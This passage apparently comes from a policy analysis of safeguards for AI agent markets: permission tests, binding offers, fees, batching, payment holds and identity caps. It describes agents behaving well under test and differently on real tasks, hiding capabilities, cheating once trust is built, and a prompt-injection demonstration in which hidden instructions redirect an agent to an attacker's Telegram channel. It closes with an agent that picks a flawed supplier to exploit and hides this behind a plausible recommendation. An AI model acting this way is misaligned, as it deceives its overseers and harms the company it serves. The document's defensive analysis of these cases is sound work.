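*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) takes the opposite approach and bases an agent's permissions on tests of whether it obeys constraints, resists false information and responds appropriately to ethical pressure. The agent's lowest score determines what it may do, from small pre-approved tasks up to modifying itself. Test certificates lose value over time, and agents face repeat tests at random times.

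An uninterpretable agent might behave well in tests and differently on real tasks. Baxi proposes continually changing the questions and using several different AI judges. This makes answers harder to memorise but does not help if the agent can tell a test from a real task. Reid and colleagues point out that testing can show that an agent has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one it has reason to hide.

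Baxi offers mathematical proofs but says that simulations or pilots are still needed. One proof shows that an agent's possible losses stay within a limit set by its test scores. The limit holds because the system caps the total penalties an agent can owe on its contracts, so it would hold even if the tests were worthless.

Contrary to another proof, the economy can become less safe as it grows, with safety defined as the average test score weighted by the money each agent has at risk. If an agent with $100 at risk scores 0.9 and a newcomer with $20 at risk scores 0.6, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

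### Binding offers

In negotiation, the equivalent of a minimum resting time is a rule that agents cannot withdraw an offer for a set period. Suppose an agent with no plan to buy sends offers to 20 sellers to find out their prices. If the offers bind it for an hour and each seller has a 10% chance of accepting in that time, the agent will make two unwanted purchases on average, with an 88% chance of making at least one.

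Honest agents would also have less freedom. An agent selling one used car could not make binding offers to ten buyers at once, because two of them might accept. It would have to approach them one at a time or charge more to cover the risk.

The analogy with exchanges fails when the recipient of an offer is part of the deception. On an exchange, anyone can trade against a false order, but in a private negotiation only the recipient can accept an offer. A seller could invent a second buyer to make a real one pay more. The invented buyer's offer can be binding without any risk, because the seller will never accept it. Agents can also bluff without making an offer, for example by claiming that another customer is interested.

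### Paid requests

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tiny taxes on interactions between agents to discourage spam, constant polling and brute-force bargaining. Suppose an agent sends a million fraudulent requests, and one in 100,000 earns it $50. It makes $500, but a fee of a tenth of a cent per request would cost it $1,000, leaving it with a loss. An honest shopping agent that asks 200 sellers for a price would pay only 20 cents.

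The same fee would not stop an agent that needs few requests. If a hotel's lowest acceptable price is between $100 and $200, an agent that halves the range with each non-binding offer can find it to within a dollar in seven tries, paying less than a cent in fees. Binding offers would work better because any offer above the hotel's minimum could become a purchase.

Fees can be a heavy burden because many of the payments agents make are very small. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected records of 66 million agent payments worth $6.1 million in total, an average of about nine cents each. A one-cent fee would add about 11% to the average payment.

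A percentage fee avoids this problem. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for markets in which agents hire each other, destroys 1% of the payment each time one agent passes work to another. The fee is meant to stop groups of accounts from hiring each other in circles to earn good ratings. The scheme can still be profitable, because faking $10,000 of business costs $100 and the better ratings might bring in $500 of profit. Honest agents also pay the fee, and those that divide a job among five specialists pay it five times.

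Requests to agents also vary more than orders on an exchange. One message can contain a simple question or 50 offers, so a flat fee per message encourages agents to pack more into each one.

### Bids collected together

Common standards now cover how agents use tools, make payments and identify themselves, but not how scarce resources are allocated, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. If a clinic gives appointments to whoever asks first, an agent that checks every second has an advantage. The clinic could remove that advantage by collecting requests for an hour and considering them together, although urgent patients would then need a separate way to get an appointment.

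An exchange uses price to choose between orders in a batch. Using price to choose between patients would favour richer ones. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency to bid with. Ideally, no user would then prefer another user's purchases and unspent currency to their own. They acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid more skilfully.

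The clinic could also draw lots, but this rewards people who control many agents. With ten appointments and 100 requests, each request has a 10% chance. If one person adds 100 more agents, that person can expect about five appointments, and everyone else's chance falls to 5%. Giving each agent an equal budget has the same weakness.

Grouping requests into batches prevents races only if whoever runs the batch cannot exploit the requests they see. Many blockchains, which are shared public records of transactions, process payments in batches, but whoever assembles a batch can choose the order within it and profit by trading ahead of others.

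### Endings nobody can predict

A random closing time would discourage agents from saving their bids for the last second, as it does in a closing auction. It could also discourage agents from building trust over many deals and then cheating when the stakes are highest, a tactic that Reid and colleagues describe.

Suppose an honest deal earns an agent $10, while cheating earns $50 but ends the relationship. If the agent knows which deal is the last, it gains by cheating on that one. If there is always a 90% chance of another deal, the agent can expect nine more on average, so staying honest is worth $100, including the current deal. At 75%, it can expect only three more, so staying honest is worth $40, less than it would earn by cheating.

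Uncertainty about when dealings will end does not deter cheating when one deal is far more valuable than the rest, because the agent can see that this is the time to cheat. The uncertainty also helps cartels, because sellers who don't know when their market will close still risk punishment for undercutting each other. If they knew the closing date, they would have a reason to undercut each other on the last day, when nobody could punish them afterwards.

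Agents that need a person's approval before they bid would be at the greatest disadvantage, because the auction might end while they wait. Reid and colleagues apply a similar idea to circuit breakers. They would hide the breakers' thresholds so that agents cannot stay just below them, but then honest users could not plan around the thresholds either.

### Payments that wait

Holding a payment for a day before it becomes final gives the owner time to stop a theft by a hijacked agent or correct a mistake. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel the purchase.

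But honest sellers wait longer for their money, and a project with five purchases that depend on each other could take five days longer. The delay is also useless if nobody checks the payments. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases a day and each takes two minutes to review, checking them all would take the owner 33 hours a day. Exempting payments under $100 would save most of that work, but a thief could then take $10,000 in just over a hundred payments. The exemption therefore needs a limit on the daily total.

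A right to cancel can also let agents withdraw freely, which binding offers were meant to prevent. An agent could order a shop's entire stock to keep it from a competitor, then cancel before paying. Reid and colleagues recommend both binding commitments and cancellation windows for important deals, but the two conflict unless cancelling carries a penalty. Exchanges avoid this problem by not letting traders cancel completed trades just because they have changed their minds.

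### When these rules can work

A rule can limit only what its operator can count, and the operator has to count the right thing. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied a system that lets agents register and receive ratings on three blockchains. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total. A limit of one transaction per person would have done little to restrict registrations there, because a single transaction could create up to 182 agents.

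The action also has to pass through a gateway that the operator controls. Payments usually do, but conversations often do not. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new Telegram connection and take messages from an attacker there. A limit on the owner's usual chat channel would not have covered those messages. The DeepMind researchers would send all outside contact through approved gateways, but acknowledge that every useful outside connection is also a possible way around the controls.

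Creating many identities must be expensive, but today it is often cheap. Doing so to gain influence or avoid a limit is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Xiong and colleagues studied three blockchains and found signs of coordinated fake identities among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The rating system stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can do it from a new account.

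Finally, the harm must depend on speed, volume or withdrawal without penalty, because friction makes each of these harder. A race for appointments depends on speed, spam on volume, and a bluff on an easy way out.

### One owner with fifty agents

Suppose a hotel site has 100 rooms for a busy weekend. Agents can hold a room for a day without paying, but each may hold only two. A reseller holds rooms, looks for guests who will pay $30 extra, and releases the rooms it can't resell. If it finds guests for 40% of the rooms, it earns an average of $12 per room held.

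The reseller can expect $24 with one agent, but it can register 50 agents for a cent each and hold every room. The table compares ways to fix the limit.

| Rule | Rooms the reseller can hold | Expected profit if it holds them all |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms per agent | 100 | $1,199.50 |
| Same limit, with a refundable $100 deposit per agent | 100 | About $1,199 |
| Same limit, with a $25 charge for each room released | 100 | −$300.50 |
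| Two rooms per verified owner | 2 | About $24 |

The refundable deposit hardly deters the reseller, who gets it back and loses only the interest, about 70 cents on $5,000 held for a day at 5% a year. A deposit works only if the reseller forfeits it for doing something the reselling scheme requires, in this case releasing rooms. Even then, a $25 charge does not stop a reseller who can pick rooms for which the chance of finding a guest is above 45%. An honest traveller who holds two rooms and releases one also pays the $25.

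A cap per owner is easier on that traveller, who could do the same for free, but the site has to know who owns each agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to an owner with a verified legal identity. Reid and colleagues note that no widely trusted organisation yet issues such credentials for agents.

The reseller could also pay other people to lend their identities. If each lender charges $10 and provides two rooms worth $24 in total, the reseller still earns $14 from each lender. A travel company may legally own the agents of thousands of customers, so the site would need to apply the cap to each customer rather than each owner. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique person, including iris scans and networks of people who vouch for each other.

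Another approach limits the trust that agents can pass on, however many identities they create. *AgentValve* (2026) caps the trust in each relationship between agents. If a thousand fake agents can reach an honest buyer only through one relationship worth $10, they have to share that $10. Ramji and colleagues used a similar idea to rate sellers through a buyer's existing network. In simulated attacks, manipulating ratings for 813 buyers cost 20% of what those buyers spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similarities between buyers. Honest newcomers would struggle at first, because nobody in the buyer's network has dealt with them.

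### One slow act that looks correct

Suppose a company asks an agent to choose a supplier of security software. The agent knows of a flaw in one supplier's product and picks that supplier because it plans to exploit the flaw. It writes a sensible recommendation and signs a contract for $9,000, below its $10,000 limit.

The agent would not withdraw its offer anyway, so making the offer binding does not constrain it. A message fee costs it a few cents. It is not trying to act before anyone else or waiting for a deadline, so neither batching nor a random ending affects it. It has only one identity, and a single purchase does not trigger a circuit breaker. The payment is held for a day for review, but the manager who reads the contract sees nothing wrong.

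A higher fee would not solve the problem. If a scheme earns $10,000 and needs a million messages, a fee of just over one cent per message makes it unprofitable. But if it needs only one message, the fee would have to exceed $10,000, which would also stop honest agents from buying software. Any friction rule strict enough to block this contract would also block an honest contract that looked the same.

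A spending limit reduces what the agent can waste on one purchase, but the flaw in the software could cause far more than $9,000 in damage. To stop the purchase, someone would have to find the flaw or discover why the agent chose the software. A single email that reveals a trade secret could also cause great damage, since no refund or cancellation can make the recipient forget it.
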